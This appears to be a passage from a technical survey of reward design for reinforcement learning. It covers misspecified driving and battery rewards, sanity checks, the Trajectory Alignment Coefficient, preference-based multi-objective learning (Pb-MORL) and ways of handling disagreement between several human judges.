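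The highway task puts a car on a three-lane road with simulated traffic. Its reward vector has components for speed, lane position and safety. The speed component rises from 0 at the minimum speed to 1 at the maximum, the lane component is 1 in the rightmost lane and 0 elsewhere, and the safety component is −1 on collision and 0 otherwise. The speed component is a measurement, but the lane component is an instruction about how to drive, and a car that leaves the rightmost lane to give a stopped vehicle more room loses reward. The safety component is the same for a scrape and a fatal crash, and it is 0 for both a near miss and careful driving. A car can follow the one ahead at a metre's distance without losing any safety reward until the traffic brakes and it crashes.

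The scale of the safety component causes a further problem. Suppose one car drives at top speed for 40 steps and crashes on the last one. Another stays at the midpoint of the speed range and arrives safely, and the two spend equal time in the right lane. Their speed returns, without discounting, are 40 and 20, and their safety returns are −1 and 0. The weighted sum favours the safe trip only if the weight on safety is more than 20 times the weight on speed. Mu and colleagues draw all weight vectors with equal probability, and only one in 21 of these (about 5%) meets that condition. With a penalty of −100 per collision, about 83% would meet it. So although the designer doesn't have to choose a trade-off, her choice of units determines which behaviour most of the weight vectors produce. (An early crash would cost more if it ended the episode, because the car would also lose its later rewards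 for speed.)

Mu and colleagues call these hand-written vectors the ground truth and use them in three ways. A scripted teacher, a program that stands in for a person, uses them to compute which of two stretches of behaviour is better. An oracle run trains the same learning algorithm directly on them, as a reference. The vectors also provide the final scores. The name "ground truth" is fair within a simulation, since nothing else defines the task. But they also argue that writing a reward function for each objective often leads to oversimplification, and −1 per discharge is a good example. They report that their learned rewards led to better policies than the oracle run on both tasks. Those policies were scored on electricity bills and discharge counts in one task, and on speed, lane position and collision counts in the other, so the results contain no evidence about battery lifespan.

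### Testing published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such problems in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them published in leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They devised eight sanity checks and applied them most thoroughly to the ten papers they had studied closely.

The simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. Staying parked is clearly better, but of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

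Another check measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a toy reward that is useful for showing the calculation. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, so this reward passes the simple check. If the car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

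$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 5/6$. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert the result to a distance. Five successful trips for every crash halfway make 5.5 trip lengths per collision, or 55 km if a trip is 10 km long.

They compared these distances with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

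If the collision penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and never improve. This is an argument for lenient penalties, but Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the agent gets better.

These results are less damaging for reward vectors than for single rewards. A reward that favours crashing over parking may measure speed and collisions well but weight them badly, and multi-objective learning leaves the weights open until later. Someone still has to choose them, and Knox and colleagues point out that most of their checks apply to that choice too. But they also found faults in the components themselves. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, such as rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for steering straight. In the closely studied papers, none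 of the eight shaped rewards explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. One of those papers acknowledged that its cars didn't take the best racing lines, partly because they always tried to return to the middle of the track.

The papers in this survey are from 2021 or earlier, so current practice may be better. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also on driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards, apart from a manual approach with eight sanity checks. It describes some of these as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. One check is whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, and nobody can check every traffic situation by hand.

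### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Most designers develop their rewards through the cycle of training, watching and adjusting that Hayes and colleagues describe. Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

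Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. The true goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

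When Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of such reward functions by how well the trained agents did on the true goal, the rankings were largely uncorrelated across learning algorithms and settings. A reward that worked well with one learning rate could fail with another. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A designer who tunes a reward until her agent succeeds has tested it only with the algorithm she used, and it may fail with a different one. Using that reward to compare algorithms is also unfair, because it favours the one she tuned it with.

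Thirty experts then each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and tried to train the best agent they could. 68% overfitted their reward function to the algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended, even though the task used a grid of only 16 cells.

Many of the experts had judged how good each state was by itself, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. An agent can earn more by never eating under these rewards, even though their order looks sensible. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns at least 0.7 per step on average. If it goes back and forth between food and water, it earns only about 0.6, even when the two are in neighbouring corners, because it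 spends several steps of each round trip both hungry and thirsty.

A designer can make the same mistake within one component. The penalty of −1 per discharge looks right for any single step, because discharging is harder on the battery than not discharging. The error appears only when one compares the total penalty for ten small discharges, −10, with the penalty for one large discharge, −1.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

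A designer can look for such errors before training. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, that measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of example behaviours. The person compares pairs of trajectories. The designer computes the return of each trajectory and checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. The coefficient is

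$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the person's ranking. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It doesn't require a true reward to compare against, and it doesn't change under potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair share the same starting conditions.

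Besides success, parking and crashing, the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues includes a fourth option, a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of a crash. The reward matches the person's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Because the formula counts all pairs equally, the score doesn't reflect how serious this one disagreement is. A designer should therefore also check which pairs are in dispute.

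Muslimani and colleagues apply the coefficient to single rewards, but it also works for one component of a reward vector, provided that the person judges only that objective. Suppose an engineer ranks four ten-step runs of the battery by wear, from least to most:

| Run | Engineer's rank | Wear return |
|---|---|---|
| No discharge | 1 | 0 |
| 5 kWh in one step | 2 | −1 |
| 5 kWh in each of ten steps | 3 | −10 |
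| 50 kWh in one step | 4 | −1 |

The component's ranking matches the engineer's on four pairs. It ties the small single discharge with the large one and wrongly ranks the large single discharge above the ten small ones. With $P=4$, $Q=1$, $X_0=1$ and $Y_0=0$, the coefficient is $3/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.55$. Without the last run, it would have been 1. The choice of examples is therefore crucial, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with clearly different behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, a very small environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

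In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Without the coefficient, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. With it, they did so 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of how the rankings differed. However, the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's true metric, so it contained no errors, and the study didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce it.

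*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, is closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, where a craft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the six participants who saw the coefficient, and in 20% for the five who didn't. With so few people, these estimates are rough (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Participants in both groups changed their weights more than 40 times on average.

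Participants only had to weigh the eight quantities in the reward, which the study assumed were sufficient for the task. Multi-objective learning postpones this weighting. Even with correct components and a score to guide them, experienced practitioners chose weights that produced agents that missed the pad in more than a third of runs. This is good evidence for not fixing the weights in advance, but we can infer little from it about whether the coefficient would help someone write the components.

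### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code from a description of the task. *ERFSL* (2026) applies this to tasks with several objectives. The model first writes the reward components, then searches for weights using text feedback. *ERFSL* separates these steps because models asked to write a whole reward function for a complex task may produce incorrect code and unbalanced weights.

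The division is sensible because an engineer can check a component that covers one requirement more easily than a long formula that covers them all. Somebody still has to make that check, because a language model asked to protect a battery could easily suggest a penalty per discharge, which is simple, plausible and runs without errors. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) note that most reward-design tools, including those based on language models, have to train agents to get feedback. This automates trial and error, so the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found is likely to be a risk here too.

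### When the objectives are already measured

Hand-written rewards can be adequate. Knox and colleagues point out that rewards in units of money are common where the explicit goal is profit or lower costs, and cite work on stock trading and tax collection. An agent that sells a block of shares can take the money it receives as its reward. The bank already records this amount, and it is the outcome the seller wants. The dam operator can likewise take her signals from a gauge and a meter, so she has to invent little of her reward vector.

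A list of objectives can be incomplete even if each one is measurable. A tax office can easily count the money it collects, but a reward based on that alone leaves out the hardship that collection may cause. Some outcomes that instruments don't measure can also be given a monetary value. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, for weighing small reductions in the risk of death against costs. Knox and colleagues suggest using such values to put all the outcomes of driving on one financial scale. With a reward vector, the designer can keep deaths and costs separate and use the official figure as a starting point for the weights. But the figure reflects what people are willing to pay to avoid a risk, so it is a value judgement rather than a measurement.

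At the other extreme, no instrument records the objective. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in video games, where developers want computer-controlled characters to behave in a human-like and enjoyable way. A program can count how often a character reaches its goal, but a character that walks into walls on the way there doesn't seem human.

To test whether a reward component measures its objective or is only a proxy, a designer can find pairs of episodes that the component scores equally and ask someone responsible for that objective whether one is better. An accountant has no reason to prefer either of two months with the same electricity bill, as long as the battery ends both with the same charge. But a battery engineer will object if a 5 kWh discharge scores the same as a 50 kWh one, and a road-safety officer will object if a careful drive scores the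 same as a near miss. If the expert is indifferent every time, the designer can treat the component as a measurement and train on it. If the expert keeps finding differences that matter, the component is a proxy, and the designer has to add what is missing or learn the reward from such judgements.

The pairs should include episodes from an agent trained on the component, because training tends to produce the behaviour that a proxy scores too highly. The designer also has to test each objective separately, because the battery task passes on cost but fails on wear.

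## Learning the reward vector from comparisons of behaviour

The penalty of −1 per discharge is a poor measure of battery wear, but a battery engineer can tell which of two runs wore the battery more. A designer can collect many such comparisons and fit a reward function to them. With several objectives, she needs a separate reward for each, and how easily she can learn them depends on the questions she asks.

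### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To fit rewards to answers, the designer needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Hwang and colleagues used to estimate a user's weights over known rewards. Here the rewards themselves are unknown. With a single objective, a teacher (a person or a program that answers comparisons) sees two segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. If their total rewards are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the teacher prefers the first with probability

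$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers the segment with the higher total depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when they differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3, so under this model mistakes are most likely when the segments are about equally good.

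A neural network predicts a reward for each state and action. Adding up its predictions over each segment gives the two totals, and the formula turns them into a predicted probability $P$. The cross-entropy loss compares this with the teacher's answer $y$, which is 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\right].$$

The loss is 0.31 if the network gave the segment that the teacher chose a 73% probability of winning, and 1.31 if it gave that segment 27%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same technique for image generators, describes the aim as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match how often people prefer each option.

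### Stating the weights in the question

A person who compares two car journeys overall has to weigh speed against safety in some way, but the answer doesn't reveal how. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models such a judgement as a combination of quality scores and weights, and lets the weights change with the pair being compared. A designer who wants a separate reward for each objective can avoid these hidden weights by stating them in the question. Mu and colleagues do this in their method, Pb-MORL (preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning). The network now predicts a reward vector, and the probability becomes

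$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}}},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the segments' discounted total reward vectors.

Suppose the first segment is better by 2 on speed and worse by 1 on safety, so $\mathbf{d} = (2,-1)$. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the weighted difference is 0.5 and the teacher prefers the first segment 62% of the time. With weights (0.2, 0.8), the weighted difference is −0.4 and the teacher prefers the first segment 40% of the time.

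A learner that knows only these two percentages can work backwards. The log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, which gives two equations:

$$0.5\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = 0.5, \qquad 0.2\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 = -0.4.$$

Multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 5 gives $d_1 + d_2 = 1$ and $d_1 + 4d_2 = -2$. Subtracting leaves $3d_2 = -3$, so $d_2 = -1$ and $d_1 = 2$. One weight vector would not have been enough, because $(2,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ all satisfy the first equation.

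Measuring the percentages accurately takes many answers. Even with 100 answers under each weight vector, the estimates of the two components would have standard errors of about 0.65 and 0.37. In practice the network learns from answers about many different pairs, since nobody asks about the same pair 100 times, and each answer moves its prediction a little. Suppose it starts by predicting $(0,0)$ for the pair. The answer "first" under equal weights pushes the prediction in the direction $(0.25, 0.25)$, and the answer "second" under weights (0.2, 0.8) pushes it in the direction $(-0.1, -0.4)$. These add up to $(0.15, -0.15)$, so both components have the right sign after two answers.

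### Pb-MORL step by step

Mu and colleagues combine this reward network with envelope Q-learning. Their algorithm repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, at random to begin with and later by its policy for some weight vector. It stores each transition together with the reward vector that the network currently predicts.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws 300 pairs of segments from this stored experience, and 10 weight vectors.
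3. The teacher compares every pair under every weight vector.
4. The reward network trains on the answers collected so far.
5. The algorithm uses the updated network to recompute the reward vector of every stored transition.
6. Envelope Q-learning trains on the stored transitions, as it would with specified rewards.

Step 5 is called relabelling. Suppose an early network predicted $(-0.2, 0.1)$ for a large discharge, and after more answers it predicts $(-0.2, -1.5)$. Without relabelling, Q-learning would train on the old vector for steps stored before the update and on the new one for later steps, and would settle on a mixture of the two. The network needs only the state and action to recompute the reward, so relabelling requires no new interaction or answers. But the Q-values still reflect the old rewards until further training updates them.

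Step 3 produces 300 × 10 = 3,000 answers in each session. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than eight hours. Mu and colleagues don't say how many sessions they ran. If one iteration of their algorithm is a 50-step episode of the battery task, a million training steps with a session every 500 iterations would mean 40 sessions and 120,000 answers, which would take a person about 330 hours. In the experiments, a scripted teacher gave the answers instead of a person.

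### Four theorems and what they need

Mu and colleagues support their approach with four theorems, based on four assumptions:

1. For any two segments of any finite length and any weight vector, there is a correct answer. The answers don't contradict each other or change over time.
2. A teacher can give these answers.
3. The task has a true reward vector, and its weighted value at any step never exceeds a fixed bound.
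4. The best policy for one weight vector is also the best for all weight vectors close to it.

Theorem 1 concerns a procedure that goes through a finite set of weight vectors and, for each, keeps every policy that no other policy beats. According to the theorem, all the policies it keeps lie on the Pareto front if the segments are infinitely long. This can fail when a weight is zero. If all the weight in the battery task is on avoiding discharges, two controllers that never discharge the battery both score 0, even if one of them keeps buying electricity to charge it. Neither beats the other, so the procedure keeps both, although the one that keeps buying electricity has a higher bill and no advantage. The proof shows that a dominating policy wins under some weight vector, but that may not be the one being tested. The theorem holds if all weights are positive, because a dominating policy then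 always has the higher weighted sum.

A corollary replaces infinite length with a number. After $H$ steps, the rest of a run can add or subtract at most $\gamma^H r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the bound on the weighted reward. If any two segments differ by at least $\delta$, their order is sure to match that of the full runs once $\delta$ is at least twice that amount, which means

$$H \geq \log_\gamma \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{2\,r_{\max}}.$$

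With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward bound of 1 and a minimum gap of 1, segments need about 528 steps to meet the condition. Mu and colleagues used segments of 3 to 10 steps. The discounted returns of two ten-step segments can differ by at most 19, while later steps can change the difference by up to 181. No segment shorter than 69 steps could meet the condition, however large the gap.

Short segments may still work. In the fruit tree task, six steps cover the whole episode, so nothing comes afterwards. In other tasks, the algorithm uses comparisons to learn rewards for single steps, and Q-learning adds these up over the long run, so the long-run returns are right if the step rewards are. The corollary is about ranking whole policies by comparing pieces of their behaviour. The algorithm never does this, so the corollary neither supports short segments nor rules them out. Short segments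 would pose a different problem for a human judge, because ten steps of battery use may not show any wear.

Theorem 2 states that the same procedure finds the entire front if the front is convex. The theorem relies on assumption 4 to ensure that a finite set of weight vectors is enough. Taken literally, this assumption means that one policy is best for all weights, which can't be true in a task with a real trade-off. In such a task, the best policy switches somewhere between the weights that favour one policy and those that favour another, and neither policy is best on both sides of that point. On the original treasure map, the switch happens at a treasure weight of about 0.128.

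A fine enough grid of weights fixes this. On the convex treasure map without discounting, a grid spacing of 0.1 misses the treasures seven and thirteen steps away, because each is the best choice only for a narrow range of weights. The narrowest range, for the treasure seventeen steps away, is about 0.018 wide, so a spacing of 0.01 finds all nine treasures that a weighted sum can single out. However, a designer without the true rewards can't calculate these widths in advance.

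Theorem 3 drops the convexity requirement. The teacher compares policies on one objective at a time, with all the weight on that objective, and the procedure removes a policy if another beats it on every objective. This would recover all ten treasures on the original map. The procedure as Mu and colleagues write it has the same difficulty with ties. The two battery controllers are equal on discharges, so neither beats the other on both objectives, and the wasteful one stays. Removing any policy that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest solves this.

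The procedure also compares every policy with every other. With four actions in each of 60 cells, the submarine has more than $10^{36}$ deterministic policies. The theorem shows that the answers contain enough information, but it doesn't give a usable method. Pb-MORL trains on weighted sums, so even with perfect answers it would find only the two ends of the original map's front.

According to Theorem 4, maximising the learned rewards gives the teacher's best policy if they put all segments in the same order as the teacher does under a given weight vector. The proof compares single runs, which is enough only if nothing is random. Suppose an episode has three possible endings that differ on one objective, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same under every weight vector. One policy always reaches the middle ending, and another reaches the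 best or the worst with equal probability. The second policy has the higher true average, 5 against 1, but the first has the higher learned average, 9 against 5. Mu and colleagues treat correct ordering of segments as equivalent to correct ordering of policies by their average return. If one assumes correct ordering of policies from the start, the theorem is true but nearly trivial, because the best policy is by definition the one ranked first.

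Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that purely ordinal comparisons aren't enough to rank policies by average return. He suggests counting ordered grades and using the counts as objectives. Suppose the engineer can grade each step's effect on the battery as severe, mild or none, but can't put numbers on the grades. The two objectives are then the number of steps graded mild or better and the number graded none. Over ten steps, ten small discharges score $(10, 0)$, one large discharge scores $(9, 9)$ and one small discharge scores $(10, 9)$. The single small discharge dominates both of the others, for any numbers that preserve the order of the grades. The counts rightly leave open the choice between ten small discharges and one large one, because it depends on how much worse "severe" is than "mild".

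### Results on five tasks

Mu and colleagues compare Pb-MORL with the oracle run, which here is envelope Q-learning. They report training curves averaged over five random seeds but no table of final scores. The table in this section gives their description of how Pb-MORL did relative to the oracle run.

| Task | Objectives | Segment length | Expected utility | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 7 | about equal | no claim |
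| Fruit tree | 6 | 6 | about equal | higher |
| Resource Gathering | 3 | 10 | close to optimal | weaker |
| Battery | 2 | 10 | higher | about equal |
| Highway | 3 | 3 and 6 | higher | higher |

These are good results for a method that never sees the specified rewards directly. The exception is Resource Gathering, where an agent on a 5 × 5 grid must bring home gold or a gem and has a 10% chance of dying whenever it meets an enemy. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are imprecise in rare cases because the true ones are almost always zero. This is plausible, since the agent gets a non-zero reward only when it dies or comes home, so many pairs of ten-step segments must be exact ties, which contain little information. More generally, the two measures can disagree when a policy is best for only a few weight vectors. Missing that policy hardly changes an average over all weight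 vectors, but it can remove a large part of the hypervolume.

An oracle run is one attempt by an imperfect algorithm to maximise the specified rewards, and it can fall far short of the best possible score, so the claim to surpass it is weaker than it sounds. In the fruit tree task, no method can exceed the true front, so Pb-MORL's higher hypervolume shows that the oracle run missed part of that front. On the highway, the oracle run's scores rose, fell sharply and recovered slowly.

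In the highway experiment, the scripted teacher compares behaviours by adding up speed, lane position and collisions, with no separate term for overtaking. Its answers therefore can't contain any information that the oracle run didn't already have. This counts against Mu and colleagues' explanation of the result, which is that comparisons emphasise relative benefits, such as safe over aggressive overtaking.

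It is more likely that the learned rewards were easier to optimise. In a six-step segment that ends in a crash, the specified safety rewards are five zeros and then −1. A network that predicts −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 gives the same total without discounting, but penalises the agent before the crash. A researcher could test this explanation by training a new agent on the finished reward network, or by adding potential-based shaping to the oracle run. If shaping closed the gap, the advantage would come from the form of the rewards rather than the comparisons. Until someone runs such a test, the results support the narrower claim that plentiful, error-free comparisons can replace the specified rewards on these tasks with little or no loss in most cases.

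### Asking about one objective at a time

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish methods that ask for judgements under stated weights from methods that ask about each objective separately. Mathematically, a question about one objective is a question with all the weight on that objective. For the pair that differs by $(2,-1)$, the teacher would call the first segment faster 88% of the time and safer 27% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and −1, so each answer bears directly on one component. With 100 answers to each question, the standard errors would be about 0.31 and 0.23, compared with 0.65 and 0.37 for the mixed weights. (This assumes that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model equally well in both cases.)

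Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used such questions with people and real robots. An annotator watches two videos side by side and says which run is better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, or that they are equal. In the most open version, the annotators choose the axes and name them in their own words. One reward model learns all the axes. It is a vision-language model that receives the name of an axis and the video frames, gives a score at each step and adds up the scores. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the axes on which the annotator judged the pair:

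$$L = -\sum_k \log P(\text{chosen run} \succ \text{other run} \mid \text{axis } k).$$

Because the model reads the name, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related, which separate networks for separate labels could not.

The policy learns to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into its instructions, rather than to maximise a weighted sum. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores on the axes she cares about. The main comparison is with a policy trained in the same way but with a single "overall quality" judgement. The table gives success rates in per cent.

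| Task | Per-axis answers | Overall answers, same number of pairs | Overall answers, more pairs | Imitating demonstrations and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94 | 64 | 77 | 65 |
| Plate toast | 70 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Fold shorts | 55 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Cube into chosen bowl | 81 | 43 | 19 | 29 |
| Average | 75 | 33 | 34 | 37 |

The toast task shows why asking annotators which run is better overall can fail. In one run, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators had no clear way to say which run was better overall, but they could easily say which was cleaner.

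Each method had only 20 trials per task, with standard errors of up to 11 percentage points. The cube task also favours separate axes by design, because a single quality score can't specify which of three bowls the robot should use. Without that task, the averages are 73% for per-axis answers and 40% for the best alternative, still a large gap. In simulation, per-axis answers again did best on every task, but not always by much. On a task that required putting two objects away in order, the success rate was 84% with per-axis answers and 79% with the same number of overall answers, a difference within the margin of error.

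How the policy uses the scores also matters. On that simulated task, Torne and colleagues also averaged the axis scores into one number and trained the policy with more weight on runs with a high average. Success dropped to 18%, although the reward model was trained on the same per-axis answers. The real-robot results are therefore evidence for combining separate questions with separate scores for the policy.

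In language models, people judge a whole answer to a prompt, and a reward model gives that answer one number. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Annotators compared answers for helpfulness in ordinary conversation, instruction following and reasoning, while experts compared answers to prompts with harmful intent for safety violations. Asking which answer was better overall would have required people who could judge both. A battery designer could likewise ask an engineer to compare wear and an accountant to compare electricity bills.

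Forcing a judge to choose the better of two behaviours on one objective causes problems when both are equally good. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a model trained on comparisons has to score one of two harmless answers as less safe. The same would happen with two careful drives on the highway. One remedy is to let the judge answer "equal", as Torne and colleagues do, though they then discard those judgements. Another is to label each answer as safe or unsafe in addition to comparing them. The harmfulness model in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) learns from both, so it can learn that the worse of two answers is still acceptable.

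### What each question asks of a person

Comparing two runs under stated weights is hard because the weights need units. Suppose a designer asks the battery engineer to compare two runs with a weight of 0.3 on the electricity bill and 0.7 on wear. One run costs 1.20 less and wears the battery slightly more. The saving contributes 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.36 to the weighted sum, but the engineer can't weigh the wear against it without knowing how much wear counts as one unit. The reward vector would define that unit, but the designer is still trying to learn the reward vector. A scripted teacher already has it and can compute the sum, whereas a person has to guess what 0.7 means. With Pb-MORL, she would have to do so ten times for each pair, with different weights each time. The experiments provide no evidence on whether people can do this consistently.

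Mu and colleagues note that people can compare behaviours when they focus on one objective, but often struggle to rank them all. They worry that asking about each objective becomes inefficient as the number of objectives grows. With their settings, however, it would take fewer questions on all five tasks than asking under each weight vector. Comparing 300 pairs on each of the battery's two objectives would take 600 judgements, compared with 3,000 under ten weight vectors. The fruit tree's six objectives would take 1,800.

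To judge behaviour on one objective, a person must understand that objective and ignore the rest. This is usually easier than making an overall judgement, although a driver who dislikes a reckless run may also underrate its speed. In the toast task, 295 pairs gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, in 41 different wordings. Torne and colleagues found that each answer took about 54% as long as an overall judgement, because the annotator watched the videos once for several answers. Answering all the questions about a pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as judging it overall. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) suggests dividing the pairs among the objectives, so that annotators judge each pair on only one. This requires no more judgements than overall questions do, but leaves each objective with a fraction of the data.

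Someone must also choose which objectives to ask about. Letting annotators name them reduces the risk of leaving one out, but Torne and colleagues fixed the objectives in advance for three of their four real tasks. Datasets of human answers on separate attributes are also rare. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), most of the detailed scores in large language-model datasets come from other language models, whose biases the reward model can inherit.

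A designer could also ask for an overall judgement without stating any weights, and allow the answer "I can't say". In the MultiPref dataset of paired language-model answers, 26% of the overall judgements are ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) leaves these out of training. Drago and colleagues argue that ties can be informative, because people may be unable to choose when each option is better on a different objective. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers, with "equally good" separate from "incomparable". The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread between the components of $\mathbf{d}$. With one choice of the model's constants, the probability of "incomparable" is 68% for a difference of $(2,-1)$ and 24% for $(2,1)$, while the probability of "first is better" is 13% and 53% respectively.

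This question is the easiest for the judge to answer, but it gives the learner less information, because the answer "incomparable" doesn't show which option is better on which objective. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. Their results are theoretical.

Separate questions leave each component with its own scale, so weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on hygiene have no fixed meaning. Torne and colleagues rescale the scores on each axis by their average and spread in the data, and *MPO* (2025) does the same with reward models for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. This makes the scores comparable in size, but the spread in a dataset doesn't measure how much a user cares about each component. Questions under stated weights do link the scales, if the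 judge understands the weights.

For the battery, the designer can combine the two approaches. She keeps the electricity bill, which is already measured in money, and learns only the wear component, from the engineer's answers about wear alone. Then she asks the operator how much he would pay to avoid the difference in wear between two runs. If he says 2.00, she rescales the wear component so that the two runs differ by 2.00. With equal weights, one unit of wear then counts as much as one unit of money, and the operator never has to judge a run by abstract weights.

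## Learning rewards from several people or from demonstrations

The battery engineer and the accountant never contradict each other because each judges a different objective. When a designer instead asks several people to compare whole behaviours, they often disagree because they weigh the objectives differently, and the designer has to decide how to handle the disagreements.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

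Suppose a taxi company can set its cars to drive fast, moderately or gently. A dispatcher cares mostly about speed and a passenger mostly about comfort. The table shows the total reward each would give a typical trip, the average of the two, and a "fair" score that counts the lower reward twice as much as the higher one.

| Driving style | Dispatcher | Passenger | Average | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
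| Fast | 10 | 2 | **6.0** | 4.67 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | **5.33** |
| Gentle | 1 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.00 |

The simplest option is to pool the answers and fit one reward to all of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the dispatcher prefers fast to moderate driving 98% of the time, and the passenger 5%. If each gives half the answers, fast driving beats moderate 51% of the time and gentle 50%, while moderate beats gentle 56%. A reward fitted to these figures gives all three styles almost the same value, because the opposing answers nearly cancel. Adikari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooled feedback acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

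The company could also learn a separate reward for each person and average the two. This keeps the size of the differences between options, and fast driving has the highest average. But the result depends on the scale of each reward. If the passenger's numbers were twice as large, moderate driving would have the highest average. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger difference means that a person chooses the option with the higher reward more reliably, so averaging gives more influence to whoever answers more consistently, who may not be the person who cares more.

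A fairness rule gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and here it selects moderate driving. Finally, the company can keep the two learned rewards separate and train a set of policies that make different trade-offs between them. None of the three driving styles dominates another, so all three would stay available, and the company could choose one after seeing each in action.

### Fixing a fairness rule in advance

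The fair score in the table is an example of the generalized Gini welfare function, which economists devised to measure income inequality, according to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It sorts the $m$ people's returns from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq u_{(m)}$, and adds them up with decreasing weights:

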